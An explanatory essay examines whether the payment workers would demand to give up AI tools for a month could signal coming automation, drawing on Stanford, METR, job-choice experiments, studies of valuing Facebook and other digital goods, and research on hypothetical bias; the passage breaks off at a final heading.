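# What workers would need to be paid to give up AI tools, as an early sign of automation

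## What the question measures and why it is being asked

Economists at Stanford University, with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and the Copenhagen Business School, have been asking American adults who use artificial intelligence whether they would accept money to give up all AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, for one month starting tomorrow. Each person answers yes or no to a single offer between $1 and $500. From a couple of thousand answers, the economists estimate how much users would need to be paid to give up the tools. The question is hypothetical, so nobody loses access or collects the money.

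The question measures willingness to accept (WTA), the smallest payment for which a person would give up something she already has. A commuter who would give up her bicycle for a month in return for $60, but not $59, has a WTA of $60. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would pay for something he does not have. A neighbour without a bicycle who would pay at most $35 to rent one has a WTP of $35. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) uses WTA because its respondents already have AI tools.

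Both measures appear side by side in Liberty Street Economics' *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access* (2026), a post on the blog of the New York Federal Reserve about AI training at work. Workers whose employers offered no training would give up 11.4 percent of their salary, on average, for the same job with training. Workers who already had access to it wanted 24.2 percent more pay to move to a job without it. (These are different people, and AI probably matters more in the jobs where employers bother to teach it, so the gap is no clean measure of how much more people ask for a thing once they own it. And about 61 percent of the first group would give up nothing at all.)

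Economists want the WTA mostly to estimate consumer surplus, which is what a good is worth to its user beyond the price she pays for it. Someone who would have paid $5 for a coffee and got it for $3 has $2 of surplus. As Nguyen points out in *What is generative AI worth?*, a person who gives up a product also stops paying for it, so a sensible respondent will subtract that saving from the payment she asks for. Suppose a subscriber gets $100 worth of use a month out of a chatbot that costs her $20. If she gives it up, she loses the $100 of use but saves the $20, so the least she should accept is $80, which is also her surplus. If her employer pays the bill, she saves nothing and should ask for the full $100.

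### Why the question came up in 2026

The Stanford group is interested in what official statistics miss. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts goods and services at the prices people pay, and most people pay little or nothing for AI. In the March 2026 survey, about one user in four had a paid subscription, including people whose employer paid. A student who relies on a free chatbot every evening adds almost nothing to GDP by using it, and that would still be true if the chatbot became twice as good. On the WTA question, the same sample of users averaged about $124 for the month, up from $98 in July 2025, though half of them would have accepted about $11. By July 2026, individual valuations had fallen slightly.

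Spending is a poor guide to value for consumers, but this is less clear for companies. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* mentions that Uber went through its AI budget in four months, and a finance department in that position is probably paying attention to what the tools cost.

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, came to the question while trying to measure how much AI speeds up skilled work, above all the work of building better AI. The usual method is a productivity trial, which randomly allows or forbids AI for people or tasks and compares the work done. In METR's trial (METR, 2026), software developers listed the jobs they meant to do, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. This works well as long as people accept doing half the work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush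 and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early 2026 a growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, though the trial had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some off. A developer who turns down $50 an hour because he would have to do half the work by hand has in effect answered the WTA question with a figure above $50 an hour.

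The problem will probably get worse, because the extra effort of working without AI grows as the tools improve. METR (2026) expects that trials might become steadily more expensive as a result.

It is easier to ask people how much AI helps them, but they are bad at judging this. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. A question about money offers a rough cross-check. If AI really doubles the value of what a worker produces, she should be willing to give up a lot to keep it. If she would give it up for a small payment, one of her two answers is wrong. METR used similar reasoning when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked them for both their uplift (the factor by which AI raises a worker's speed or the value of her output) and their hypothetical willingness to accept (WTA),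 the payment they would need to give up AI tools.

METR considered the WTA answers weak evidence, partly because most of the value AI adds to a salaried employee's output goes to her employer. She might give up a tool worth thousands of dollars a month to the company for a few hundred, because that is roughly what it is worth to her. To capture the rest, a survey would have to ask how much an employer would need to be paid to withdraw AI tools from its staff. METR recommends that future surveys ask this as well.

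### What a high price can mean

The Stanford economists set out to measure welfare, and METR set out to check claims about productivity. Using either kind of study to forecast automation requires a further argument, which is roughly that the more of a job a tool does, the more work its user must do without it, and the more money she will want to give it up. If that amount rises year after year in some occupation, the tool may be on its way to doing the whole job, and the increase will have begun before anyone lost a job.

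If that were right, the price would be a leading indicator, a measure that moves before an outcome reliably enough to forecast it. Building permits are an example, since builders take them out some months before the houses go up. People who track the automation of AI research already use the term for something else. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) treat AI systems' scores on research tasks as a leading indicator of their potential to do that research, but caution that scores can show automation getting closer without showing how far off it is. None of the fourteen metrics they propose is a price for giving up AI, and the closest is a staff survey about productivity.

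Writers use "automation" to mean different things. Here it means a machine doing a task that someone used to be paid to do, as distinct from helping that person do it. Telephone switchboard operators are the standard example, since equipment now connects the calls and the job is gone. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) contrasts them with its own writer, whose job the internet changed but did not eliminate. The writer can now look up a cited article from the desk instead of walking to the library stacks, and so checks many more of them. Chan and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any use of AI to carry out part of the research process, from suggesting hypotheses to running whole teams of artificial researchers. That definition is reasonable for tracking degrees of automation, but it puts the blogger and the switchboard operator on the same scale, and a forecast of job losses has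 to distinguish between them.

If a worker would give up AI tools only for a high price, that might be a sign of any of three things. The tools may be useful, so that anyone in that line of work would do better with them. The worker may have come to depend on them, meaning that part of the loss from giving them up exists only because she has adapted to having them. Or the tools may be about to take over the work.

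Usefulness and dependence are easy to confuse because people feel them together. One developer in METR's later trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The car is useful because it is faster than walking, even for someone who has never ridden in one. But suppose the developer had also moved to the far edge of the city because a car was always available. A month on foot would now be much worse than it was before he ever took a ride, and that difference is dependence.

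One worker's case can show how the readings differ. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) imagine several AI tools that an airline might buy for its aircraft mechanics, a trade with 161,000 people in the United States and median pay of $79,000 a year. With one of these tools, the Assistant, the mechanic uploads diagnostic data, photographs and notes from the aircraft bay, and the software recommends tests and procedures, fills in the regulatory paperwork and estimates when the plane can fly again. The mechanic still needs her training and experience, because she has to judge the recommendations and then do the repair.

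Suppose a certified mechanic has worked with the Assistant for two years, and a surveyor asks what she would need to be paid to go a month without it. She says $800, about an eighth of her monthly pay. Some of that, say $500, covers slower fault-finding and evenings of paperwork, which would bother any mechanic who lost the tool, however recently she got it. The other $300 reflects how she has changed. She no longer keeps her own notebook of odd faults, she has lost track of which form goes with which repair, and for the first couple of weeks she would be worse at the job than she was before she had the Assistant. The tool is useful to her and she depends on it, but it is not about to replace her, because it can do nothing without a trained mechanic in the bay.

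The survey would record only the $800. A younger colleague who had used the Assistant since he began learning the trade might give the same answer as her with the proportions reversed, $300 for usefulness and $500 for dependence.

Acemoglu and colleagues also imagine a different product, which they call an Automator. Cameras and sensors on a hard hat guide the wearer through each inspection and repair, so an airline can hire people with no certificate or special training. This tool does take over the expert part of the work, and the prices workers put on it would be odd. A newcomer can't do the job without it, so he might ask for a whole month's wages or refuse any offer. If the airline has laid off the certified mechanic whose skill the tool made unnecessary, she no longer uses it, and nobody would ask her. The Stanford survey, for example, screens out people who have never used generative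 AI. If she uses a chatbot at home, she could get into the sample, but she would be putting a price on the chatbot rather than the Automator.

If the price workers would accept to give up an AI tool rises with automation among those still using it, that price may still leave out people whom automation has already hurt. This makes it harder to use the price to forecast automation, even if everyone answers honestly.

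There is also reason to expect workers to demand high payments for giving up AI tools long before the tools can replace them. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that an automation tool has to work almost flawlessly almost all the time, because no one is there to catch its mistakes, whereas a tool that helps an expert can be wrong fairly often and still be useful. A stethoscope, for example, helps a doctor without making any decisions. This standard for automation looks too strict for work in which errors are easy to fix, and plenty of employers will accept a machine that is somewhat worse than a person and costs much less. But the standard seems about right for aircraft maintenance, where a mechanic could value her Assistant highly for many years even if it never came near the reliability an airline would need to replace her.

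The Stanford team asked users about job loss separately rather than inferring it from the price. About one in five thought it very or somewhat likely that new technology would eliminate their present job within five years.

Before researchers can treat the price as possible evidence about automation, they have to decide who gives up what, ask in a way that gives people a reason to answer truthfully, and estimate a figure from yes-or-no answers. They also have to allow for people's tendency to ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it, separate usefulness from dependence, and account for how a worker's loss depends on whether her colleagues and competitors also go without AI. Only then does it make sense to compare the price with the results of productivity trials and test whether it rises before automation does.

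## Deciding who gives up what

Half of the AI users whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed in March 2026 would have gone a month without AI for about $11. In METR's survey from the same spring, the median technical worker would have given up 29 percent of a month's salary to keep AI for that month, which is $2,900 for someone who earns $120,000 a year. Some of this gap arises because Brynjolfsson and colleagues sampled American adults who use AI for any purpose, while METR surveyed people who program or do research for a living. The rest comes from differences in what the researchers asked people to give up and in the form of payment.

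### Which tools, which uses and how long

The payment people want for giving up a single product mostly reflects how much better it is than the next best alternative. In studies from 2016 and 2017 where the answers had real consequences, the median Facebook user wanted $37.76 to leave the site for a month, according to slides by Brynjolfsson (2025). Those who used Instagram and YouTube less asked for more money, presumably because they had fewer alternatives. Someone who gives up only ChatGPT can switch to Gemini, so she might ask for very little even if she relies heavily on chatbots. If Gemini improved, she would ask for even less to give up ChatGPT, although AI as a whole had become more useful to her.

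That is a good reason to ask about all AI tools at once, as both surveys did. But people disagree about what counts as an AI tool. One respondent may think only of chatbots, while another includes AI summaries in search results and autocomplete in a code editor. The category also grows every year as companies build AI into more products, so an annual survey could show a rising price even if no single tool had become more valuable.

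For most workers, whether to count private use matters less than it might seem. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people would hand over to AI agents, respondents put the highest monthly price on help at work, with a median of $8.99. The median was $5 for areas such as personal finance, household management and creative work, $3 for travel and $2 for emotional support. These are amounts people would pay to get a service, so they are not directly comparable with the $11. People who wanted AI to take over more of a task were also more likely to pay something for it. But among people who would pay, those who wanted more automation did not reliably offer more, which is a small reason not to treat the size of a price as a measure of automation.

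The payment people would need also depends on how long they give up the tools. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the yearly consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States at $172 billion, which is 115 million users times $124.50 a month times twelve months. This assumes that people would need the same payment for every month as for the first. A student can put off a good deal of work for one month, but not for a year, so she might need more for the later months. She would also relearn her old habits, so she might need less. For an employer the second effect is probably stronger, because a company has time to hire people to make up for the lost tools over a year, but not over a month.

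Researchers must also choose whether to state offers in cash or as a share of salary. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' offers stopped at $500, so someone who wanted $2,900 would be recorded only as having refused. A share of salary has no such ceiling, and it lets researchers compare a PhD student with a senior engineer on the same scale. It also has a longer history in marketing. *AI is so indispensable to this profession* (Daniel, 2023) reported a survey by the software vendor AlphaSense in which 41 percent of people using generative AI for market research preferred a 10 percent pay cut to losing their tools. But researchers need to know a person's salary to compute a share, and salary information was one of the weak points in METR's survey.

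### METR's survey of technical workers

METR found its 349 respondents on GitHub (a site where programmers share code), in university and conference directories, on X, and through its own staff and their professional networks. This is a convenience sample, made up of people the researchers could reach rather than people drawn at random. About 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, though its staff and their contacts responded far more often. About 70 percent of the respondents received money for taking part, $200 on average. The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. They had been programming for 12 years on average, and half regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

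The people who agreed to take METR's long survey about AI probably use it more, or feel more strongly about it, than the 98 percent who didn't. Rethink Priorities' *LLM industry survey* (2025), an earlier survey of tech workers, found that half of them used language models for two hours a week or less, and that they expected to be only modestly less productive without the models. The tools improved a lot between the two surveys, but METR's recruiting might account for some of the difference in results.

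Before asking about money, METR tried to find out how much more valuable AI made people's work, rather than how much faster. Someone who uses AI to build a small website may finish thirty times as fast as she would by hand. If she spends a tenth of her week on it and does everything else at her old speed, her average speed is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9 times what it was. But the website may have very little value, and she wouldn't have made it without AI.

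METR therefore asked respondents about value in three ways: how many months they would have needed to deliver last month's value without AI, how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have delivered without it. The median gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question, compared with 3 times for speed. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group. Seven people claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two of the questions. METR could look at the published work of two of them, and it concluded that both had overstated the gain.

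The money question was meant as a check on these answers, and the figures seem to fit, though probably by coincidence. The lowest of METR's three medians is 1.4, and a worker whose output is 1.4 times what it would be without AI would lose about 29 percent of it if she lost the tools. There is no reason for the price she would accept to give them up to equal that loss, as the next part explains.

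METR called the evidence weak and had doubts about both the data and the reasoning. It did not know what its respondents earned, so it had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic language model, estimate their base pay from their employer and location, and it checked only some of the estimates. Base pay leaves out bonuses and company shares, which can be a big part of what a software engineer earns. It is also a very poor guide for founders who pay themselves almost nothing.

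The answers also varied enormously, and some exceeded 100 percent of the person's estimated salary. METR's filter for bad data gave one point to an answer of at least five times the salary and a second point at twenty times, but it removed only people with more than five points, so an absurd price alone never got anyone removed. Some answers above 100 percent may be reasonable, though. METR describes the question as one about willingness to accept, yet it reports the results as what people would "sacrifice" or "pay". Anyone can ask for more than their whole salary, even though few people could pay that much. A founder whose company would miss a launch might want three months' pay to go one month without AI.

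If METR ran the survey again, it would change the money question in three ways. It would actually take away people's AI access for a month with some probability, so that their answers had consequences, because people often name different sums when the money is not real. It would also ask how much employers would need to be paid, and how much people would need to be paid to give up other work tools, such as the internet or their calendar.

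This last change might be the most useful for anyone interested in automation. If the median worker wanted 29 percent of her salary to give up AI and 25 percent to give up her calendar, the first figure would no longer look like a sign of anything dramatic. Workers would probably want a very large sum to give up the internet, and most people who depend on it still have jobs. Stanford's business school describes a similar experiment, in which economists ranked Facebook and nine other digital products by how willing people were to stop using each for a month. People were least willing to give up Google Search.

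However, one should not add such prices together. A programmer might reasonably want 60 percent of her pay to give up the internet and 60 percent to give up her laptop, because she can hardly work if she loses either one.

### The worker's price and the employer's price

If AI doubles the value of an engineer's output, she would not necessarily give up half her pay to keep using it. Most of the loss from working without it would fall on her employer, who will pay her the same next month whether she finishes ten features or five. Even if the loss fell on her, she might need that half of her pay for rent, and people give up their first hundred dollars much more readily than their last.

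What she would actually need has four parts:

*Worker's price = share of the gain that reaches her + effort saved + private use + career risk*

The employer's calculation is shorter:

*Employer's price = output lost − tool costs*

Here "output lost" means the part of the output that the employer would have kept, after any bonus to the worker. The table uses invented figures for an engineer who earns $10,000 a month. Her work is worth $28,000 a month to her employer with AI and $14,000 without it, so the gain from AI is $14,000 a month.

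| One month without AI (illustration) | Worker | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in output, $14,000, of which 5 percent reaches her as a bonus | $700 | $13,300 |
| Effort saved: 20 hours of tedious work she would pay $40 an hour to avoid | $800 | |
| Private use | $50 | |
| Career risk | $450 | |
| Tool costs | | −$1,000 |
| **Price** | **$2,000** | **$12,300** |

She would ask for 20 percent of her salary instead of 50 percent, and her employer would ask for six times as much as she would. If she paid for the tools herself, the $1,000 would come off the amount she asks for instead of her employer's. If she owned the company, both columns would apply to her. METR's median therefore combines answers from people who capture very different shares of the gain.

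It is unclear how much of the gain from AI reaches workers, and in the long run they may end up worse off. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models an employer who can't write effort into a contract and has to reward good results instead. In the model, AI makes satisfactory work much easier to produce, so a worker gains less by trying harder, and the employer has to offer a bigger reward to get excellent work. Some firms respond by replacing well-paid, demanding jobs with badly paid, easy ones, even where the demanding jobs created more value overall. This is only a model, but many workers expect something like it. In an Ipsos survey reported in Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026), 51 percent of American workers thought AI at work would only or mostly benefit owners and executives, and 6 percent thought most of the benefit would go to workers.

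For many workers, the effort saved may be the largest part of what they would give up. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed a representative sample of Korean workers for the Bank of Korea and found that generative AI cut working time by 3.8 percent, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. But workers who saved more time did not produce noticeably more, and Suh and Oh conclude that they mostly took the time as leisure on the job.

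If the engineer in the table did the same, her output would not change, and she would lose the $700 bonus. Her price would fall only to $1,300. Her employer's price would fall from $12,300 to −$1,000, so the company would save money by taking the tools away. A worker's high price therefore doesn't show that AI has raised output, let alone that it is about to replace anyone.

Career risk can raise or lower the price of giving up AI. Some employers want workers to use it. Meta considers AI use in performance reviews (Landymore, 2026, *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*), so a month without it could hurt an employee there. But *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 studies with 4,956 participants, who consistently paid workers less for using AI, including when they paid real gig workers real money. A freelance illustrator with clients like that might gain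 from promising a month of work without AI, and career risk would then lower the amount she would ask for.

The employer's price has a clear advantage for studying automation because it can include work that AI has taken over entirely. A company that has replaced its ten support agents with a chatbot would want enough money to cover the work those agents used to do. A survey of workers would miss those agents, just as it would miss the laid-off aircraft mechanic. But nobody has yet collected employers' prices in this way, and it isn't obvious who should answer for the company. METR suggests asking managers or productivity researchers how much AI adds to their colleagues' work, since they are closer to the decision about what to spend, but a manager who persuaded the company to buy the tools might be biased.

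### What employers spend on AI

Spending records suggest that tool costs vary widely. *When AI Costs More Than the Engineer* (Tunguz, 2026) puts AI spending per engineer per year at $89,000 in the top 1 percent of software companies and $137 in the median one, but these are a venture capitalist's estimates and should be used with care. At the median company, tool costs hardly matter, and the employer's price is simply the output it would lose. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) gives $7,500 per employee per month for the heaviest spenders, which would lower the employer's price in the table from $12,300 to $5,800.

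Several companies have decided they were spending too much on AI. Salesforce's chief operating officer, Miguel Milano, set monthly limits for staff in sales, customer success and services, according to Business of GTM's *Salesforce Memo Sets AI Token Budgets of $100 to $1,000* (2026). (Tokens are the short pieces of text that AI companies count to charge for use.) Technical sales staff get $1,000 a month and non-technical sellers $100. Anyone who wants to exceed their limit by more than 20 percent has to show that the extra spending will pay for itself. JPMorgan caps some users of Claude Code at $2,000 a month, and Coinbase caps some staff at between $500 and $5,000 a week.

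A cap shows roughly where a company thinks the next dollar of AI stops being worth a dollar, while the employer's price depends on what all the dollars together are worth, so these caps aren't employers' prices. According to Milano, a Salesforce team that tried out the limits was well under budget by the second month with no drop in output. The last few hundred dollars had therefore bought very little, but the team might still have been in serious trouble with no AI at all. A cap does suggest that the employer's price is above zero, since otherwise the sensible limit would be zero.

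Some people in the technology industry have proposed treating AI budgets as a form of pay. In March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he could imagine giving every engineer tokens worth about half their base salary, in addition to that salary, and called token allowances a recruiting tool in Silicon Valley. Angelo (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang thinks $1 trillion won’t be enough*, reported the remarks under a headline that describes Huang as already paying engineers this way, but he was talking about the future. Huang has a financial interest in the idea because Nvidia sells the chips that process the tokens. Gai (2026), in *The Token Career Conundrum*, wrote in May that no major company had publicly put the idea into practice.

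If companies did offer such a choice, economists could observe what people gave up for AI access. Gai imagines a marketing professional choosing between a job at $150,000 with a billion tokens and a job at $180,000 with none. At the price Gai uses elsewhere in the same column, half a cent per thousand tokens, a billion tokens cost $5,000. Even if she couldn't do her job without AI, the candidate should take the $180,000 and buy her own tokens, provided the second employer lets her use them. Because she can replace the token budget at the market price, economists would learn little from her choice about how much she would need to be paid to give up AI altogether.

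### Job offers with and without AI

A choice between jobs is better designed when it keeps the candidate from buying the tool elsewhere. In *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) recruited 379 American workers from the online platform Prolific to write an article of 200 to 250 words, either an argumentative essay or a short story. Each person chose between two offers. The first paid $3 for writing alone, and the second paid a random amount between $1.50 and $4.50 for writing with ChatGPT. The writers then did the job they had chosen, at the pay offered. For one group, ChatGPT only polished their text, while for the other it wrote the first draft and revised it on request.

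From these choices Li and colleagues estimated the pay at which half the writers would take the AI offer. With ChatGPT drafting, it was $2.15, so the typical writer would forgo $0.85, or 28.3 percent of the $3. With ChatGPT only polishing, she would forgo $0.10. (The 28.3 percent is close to METR's 29 percent, but one is a share of a $3 fee and the other a share of a month's salary, and I would not read anything into it.)

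These writers earned a fixed fee per article, so they kept any time they saved. Li and colleagues estimated that an average writer would take 13.7 minutes alone and 11.3 minutes with ChatGPT drafting. Writing without ChatGPT paid about $13 an hour, so the 2.4 minutes saved are worth about 52 cents. The other 33 cents must be for something else, perhaps easier work or a better chance at the $2 bonus for the top tenth of articles.

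The effort explanation doesn't fit very well, though. Writers gave up $1.24 for help with drafting a story and only $0.45 for help with an essay, but those with ChatGPT reported a lower mental load only on the essays. The writers chose after watching a two-minute video, before they had tried the arrangement, so the amounts reflected what they expected from it. People who have used AI at work for a year should know better what they would be losing, which is a reason to ask existing users.

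Writers' confidence in their own ability also mattered. Among essay writers, the more confident would give up $0.17 in pay for ChatGPT's drafting, and the less confident would give up $0.68. Confident story writers wanted extra pay to accept its polishing. If this carries over to other work, the most skilled people in an occupation may put a low dollar value on the tool that makes their skill less scarce.

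The job in Li and colleagues' experiment lasted fifteen minutes, so participants had no reason to consider whether it would still exist in five years. *Generative AI and Career Choices* (Gschwendt, Viarengo and Zöllner, 2026) adds that risk to the choice. In early 2025, 7,285 Swiss adolescents aged about 15 each chose three times between two imaginary careers. The careers differed in monthly salary, the share of tasks done with generative AI, whether employers encouraged further training, and the risk that new technology would replace the whole occupation within five years. The choices were hypothetical, but most Swiss pupils pick a career path at about this age, so it was a natural question to ask them.

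On average, the adolescents wanted 113 Swiss francs more a month, or 1.6 percent of a typical salary, for a career in which they would do another 20 percent of their tasks with AI. They wanted 853 francs more for an extra 20 percentage points of automation risk. Gschwendt and colleagues separated the two and found that the dislike of AI depended on the risk. If the risk stayed the same, the adolescents would give up 101 francs a month to work with AI more, and 157 francs if the career also came with further training. If the risk rose as well, they wanted 117 francs for the additional AI, on top of what they wanted for the risk.

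The price can therefore change sign depending on whether fear of automation affects the answer. It doesn't affect the answer to the one-month question, because giving up a coding assistant for a month does nothing to make an engineer's job safer. She can be terrified of the tool and still want $2,000 to work without it. In a choice between careers, the same fear would make her ask for more money to take the job with AI. As automation came closer, the price of giving up the tool for a month might keep rising even as workers began to want extra pay for careers with AI. A survey that asked only the one-month question would miss this change.

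## Asking so that the answers hold

The Stanford economists' offer of $80 to go a month without AI is hypothetical, so a chatbot user has no particular reason to lie but little reason to think hard about her answer. A question is incentive-compatible if the answer has real consequences and the truthful answer serves the respondent best. Researchers can easily add consequences by announcing that they will hold a few people to their answers, but whether the truthful answer is also best for the respondent depends on the form of the question.

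### Four ways to ask

The simplest method is to ask an open question, such as "What is the least you would take?" METR's technical workers named their own figures, which allowed some of them to ask for more than 100 percent of their salary. An open question gets an exact number from each person, so even a small sample provides a lot of information. But hardly anyone has practice pricing a month without software, and some people will treat the question as the start of a negotiation. If the researchers really paid whatever respondents asked for, respondents would have good reason to ask for more than their true price.

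A price list removes the incentive to haggle. The respondent sees a column of offers, say $10, $20 and so on up to $200, and says yes or no to each. If she refuses everything up to $50 and accepts everything from $60 up, her WTA is between $50 and $60. The researchers then pick one row at random and carry out her choice. Refusing the low offers can't get her a better price, because her answers don't affect which row is picked. But the list also gives respondents an idea of what a normal answer would be. Someone with no firm price in mind may start accepting near the middle, and would probably start higher on a list that ran to $1,000.

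The most familiar format is a single yes-or-no offer, which the Stanford survey used. People answer the same kind of question whenever they look at a price tag. If there is some chance that the offer is real, the respondent should say yes exactly when it exceeds her WTA. But researchers learn little from each answer, since someone who refuses $80 might want $81 or $8,000, so they need thousands of respondents.

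The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, which its three inventors published in 1964, gets an exact figure without rewarding people who exaggerate. For a month without AI it would go like this:

1. The user names the smallest payment she would accept.
2. The researchers draw a price at random between $0 and $100.
3. If the price is at least as high as her figure, she gives up the tools and receives the price drawn, whatever figure she named.
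4. If the price is lower than her figure, she keeps the tools and receives nothing.

Her figure determines whether she trades, but not how much she is paid. Suppose a month of AI is really worth $60 to her. The table shows her gain or loss after subtracting the $60 of use she gives up if she trades.

| Price drawn | She names $60 (the truth) | She names $80 | She names $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | No trade: $0 | No trade: $0 | Trade: −$10 |
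| $70 | Trade: +$10 | No trade: $0 | Trade: +$10 |
| $90 | Trade: +$30 | Trade: +$30 | Trade: +$30 |

If she names $80, she misses every trade at a price between $60 and $80. Those trades would have gained her $10 on average, and the price falls in that range one time in five, so naming $80 costs her $2 on average. Naming $40 also costs her $2 on average, because she sometimes has to give up the tools for less than they are worth to her. In general, naming a figure *d* dollars too high or too low costs her (*d*/100) × (*d*/2), or *d*²/200, on average.

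That is a weak incentive, since an error of $5 costs the respondent about 12 cents on average. If the researchers carry out only one answer in 200, even an error of $20 costs an average of one cent, so a respondent who finds the rules confusing has almost no financial reason to work them out. People probably take such questions seriously because they think they might actually lose the product. Somewhat reassuringly, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, tried both this procedure and yes-or-no offers on Facebook users and found no statistically significant difference in the results.

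### What people say and what they do

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would do for money and what they do when the money is real. Most of the evidence concerns willingness to pay, where people tend to say they would pay more than they actually do. List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, pooled 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their preferences by a factor of about three.

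That factor is often too high. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) collected 83 comparisons of stated and actual payments from 28 studies. The stated amount averaged 2.6 times the actual one, but the median ratio was only 1.35. A few extreme experiments, including one with a ratio of 25, account for much of the difference. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* later pooled 462 observations from 87 studies and found a factor of two.

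Economists long assumed that the bias was worse for willingness to accept (WTA) than for willingness to pay (WTP), partly because of List and Gallet's result. When Murphy and colleagues re-examined List and Gallet's data, they found only eight WTA observations. Two came from a single 1987 study that had measured stated and actual values by different methods. Their ratios of stated to actual value were at least 17 times the average of the others, and the apparent difference between WTA and WTP depended on them. Murphy and colleagues thought the WTA evidence was too thin to use and left it out of their own analysis.

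The evidence has improved since. Penn and Hu (2021), in *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept*, assembled 86 records from 21 studies, and most of the records showed no bias or less than is usual for willingness to pay. In their own field experiment, people wanted about the same amount for a container of honey whether or not the sale was real. Liu and Tian (2021), in *Downward Hypothetical Bias in the Willingness to Accept Measure for Private Goods*, used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure with people trading livestock in China and found that hypothetical answers were about 12 percent too low. Sellers asked for more as the chance of having to complete the sale rose from 25 to 75 to 100 percent.

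Both kinds of bias could arise because people agree too easily to trades that will never happen. Buyers would accept high prices, which inflates their WTP, and sellers would accept low offers, which deflates their WTA. This fits Brynjolfsson's report that Facebook users wanted more money to leave the site when the offer was real. The median of about $11 for a month without AI could therefore be too low, though nobody has shown that it is. The 12 percent figure for Chinese livestock is little guide to how large the error might be for chatbots.

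When real consequences are impossible, researchers can still reduce the bias inexpensively. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018), which reviewed more than 500 articles and analysed 131 studies, found four techniques that helped. Researchers can ask people to choose between options instead of naming a price, warn them beforehand that people tend to answer such questions inaccurately (known as "cheap talk"), tell them that their answers may affect what happens, or ask them afterwards how certain they were.

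### A month without Facebook

The Stanford AI survey is modeled on a 2019 study by Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers. One large difference is that participants in the 2019 study could actually lose access to the product, Facebook. A market research firm recruited representative samples of American users, 1,497 in the summer of 2016 and 1,388 a year later. Each person got one offer, between $1 and $1,000, to give up Facebook for a month. The economists told participants that they would pick one in every 200 at random and carry out that person's choice. If that person had accepted the offer, the economists would pay at the end of the month, after verifying that the person had stayed off Facebook.

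With samples of that size, they would have picked only about seven people a year. The chance of being picked gave everyone else a reason to take the question seriously, at very little cost.

The median user wanted $48.49 in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017, a fall of 22 percent. But the 95 percent confidence intervals (roughly, the ranges of values compatible with the data) overlap, running from $32.04 to $72.24 in the first year and from $27.19 to $51.97 in the second. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not think they could tell whether the fall was part of a trend. Detecting a one-fifth rise in AI's value from one year to the next, within a single occupation, would require much larger samples.

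The answers were sensible in other ways. People who spent more time on Facebook or had more friends there wanted more money to leave. The median user wanted 2.7 times as much for two weeks away as for one week, and 4.5 times as much for a month, so people evidently took the length of time into account.

In a Dutch laboratory, where the economists could monitor use more closely, students wanted a median of €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month, €97 for Facebook, €59 for digital maps, €6.79 for Instagram and €0 for Twitter. They said in interviews that they coordinated their whole lives through WhatsApp. Few Americans would rank these services the same way, so prices from one population may not hold in another.

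To cover whole categories of product, the economists used hypothetical choices instead of ones with real consequences. In both years, they used Google Surveys to ask people whether they would give up, say, every search engine for a year in return for a stated sum. They collected 64,940 answers, about 500 for each price in each year.

| Median price for one year without | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
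| Search engines | $14,760 | $17,530 |
| Email | $6,139 | $8,414 |
| Maps | $2,693 | $3,648 |
| Video | $991 | $1,173 |
| E-commerce | $634 | $842 |
| Social media | $205 | $322 |
| Messaging | $135 | $155 |
| Music | $140 | $168 |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that people value search and email so highly partly because many need them for their jobs. That makes these the most useful comparisons for AI at work, and also the least certain figures, with a 2017 confidence interval for search of $13,947 to $22,080.

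A second method, best–worst scaling, gave very different results for the same goods. Respondents see several short lists of losses and pick the best and the worst from each. The lists mixed the loss of 19 digital goods and 6 other goods with pay cuts of various sizes. On average, people ranked a year without any search engine between earning $500 less and earning $1,000 less. They ranked a year without toilets at home as worse than earning $20,000 less.

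A year of search is worth $17,530 by one method and under $1,000 by the other. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that taking a pay cut is like paying, and people usually pay less for a thing than they would demand to give it up. But the two methods ranked the goods in mostly the same order, with a correlation of 0.91 between the valuations, so rankings seem to depend much less on the method than dollar amounts do.

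### Whether a steady bias spoils a trend

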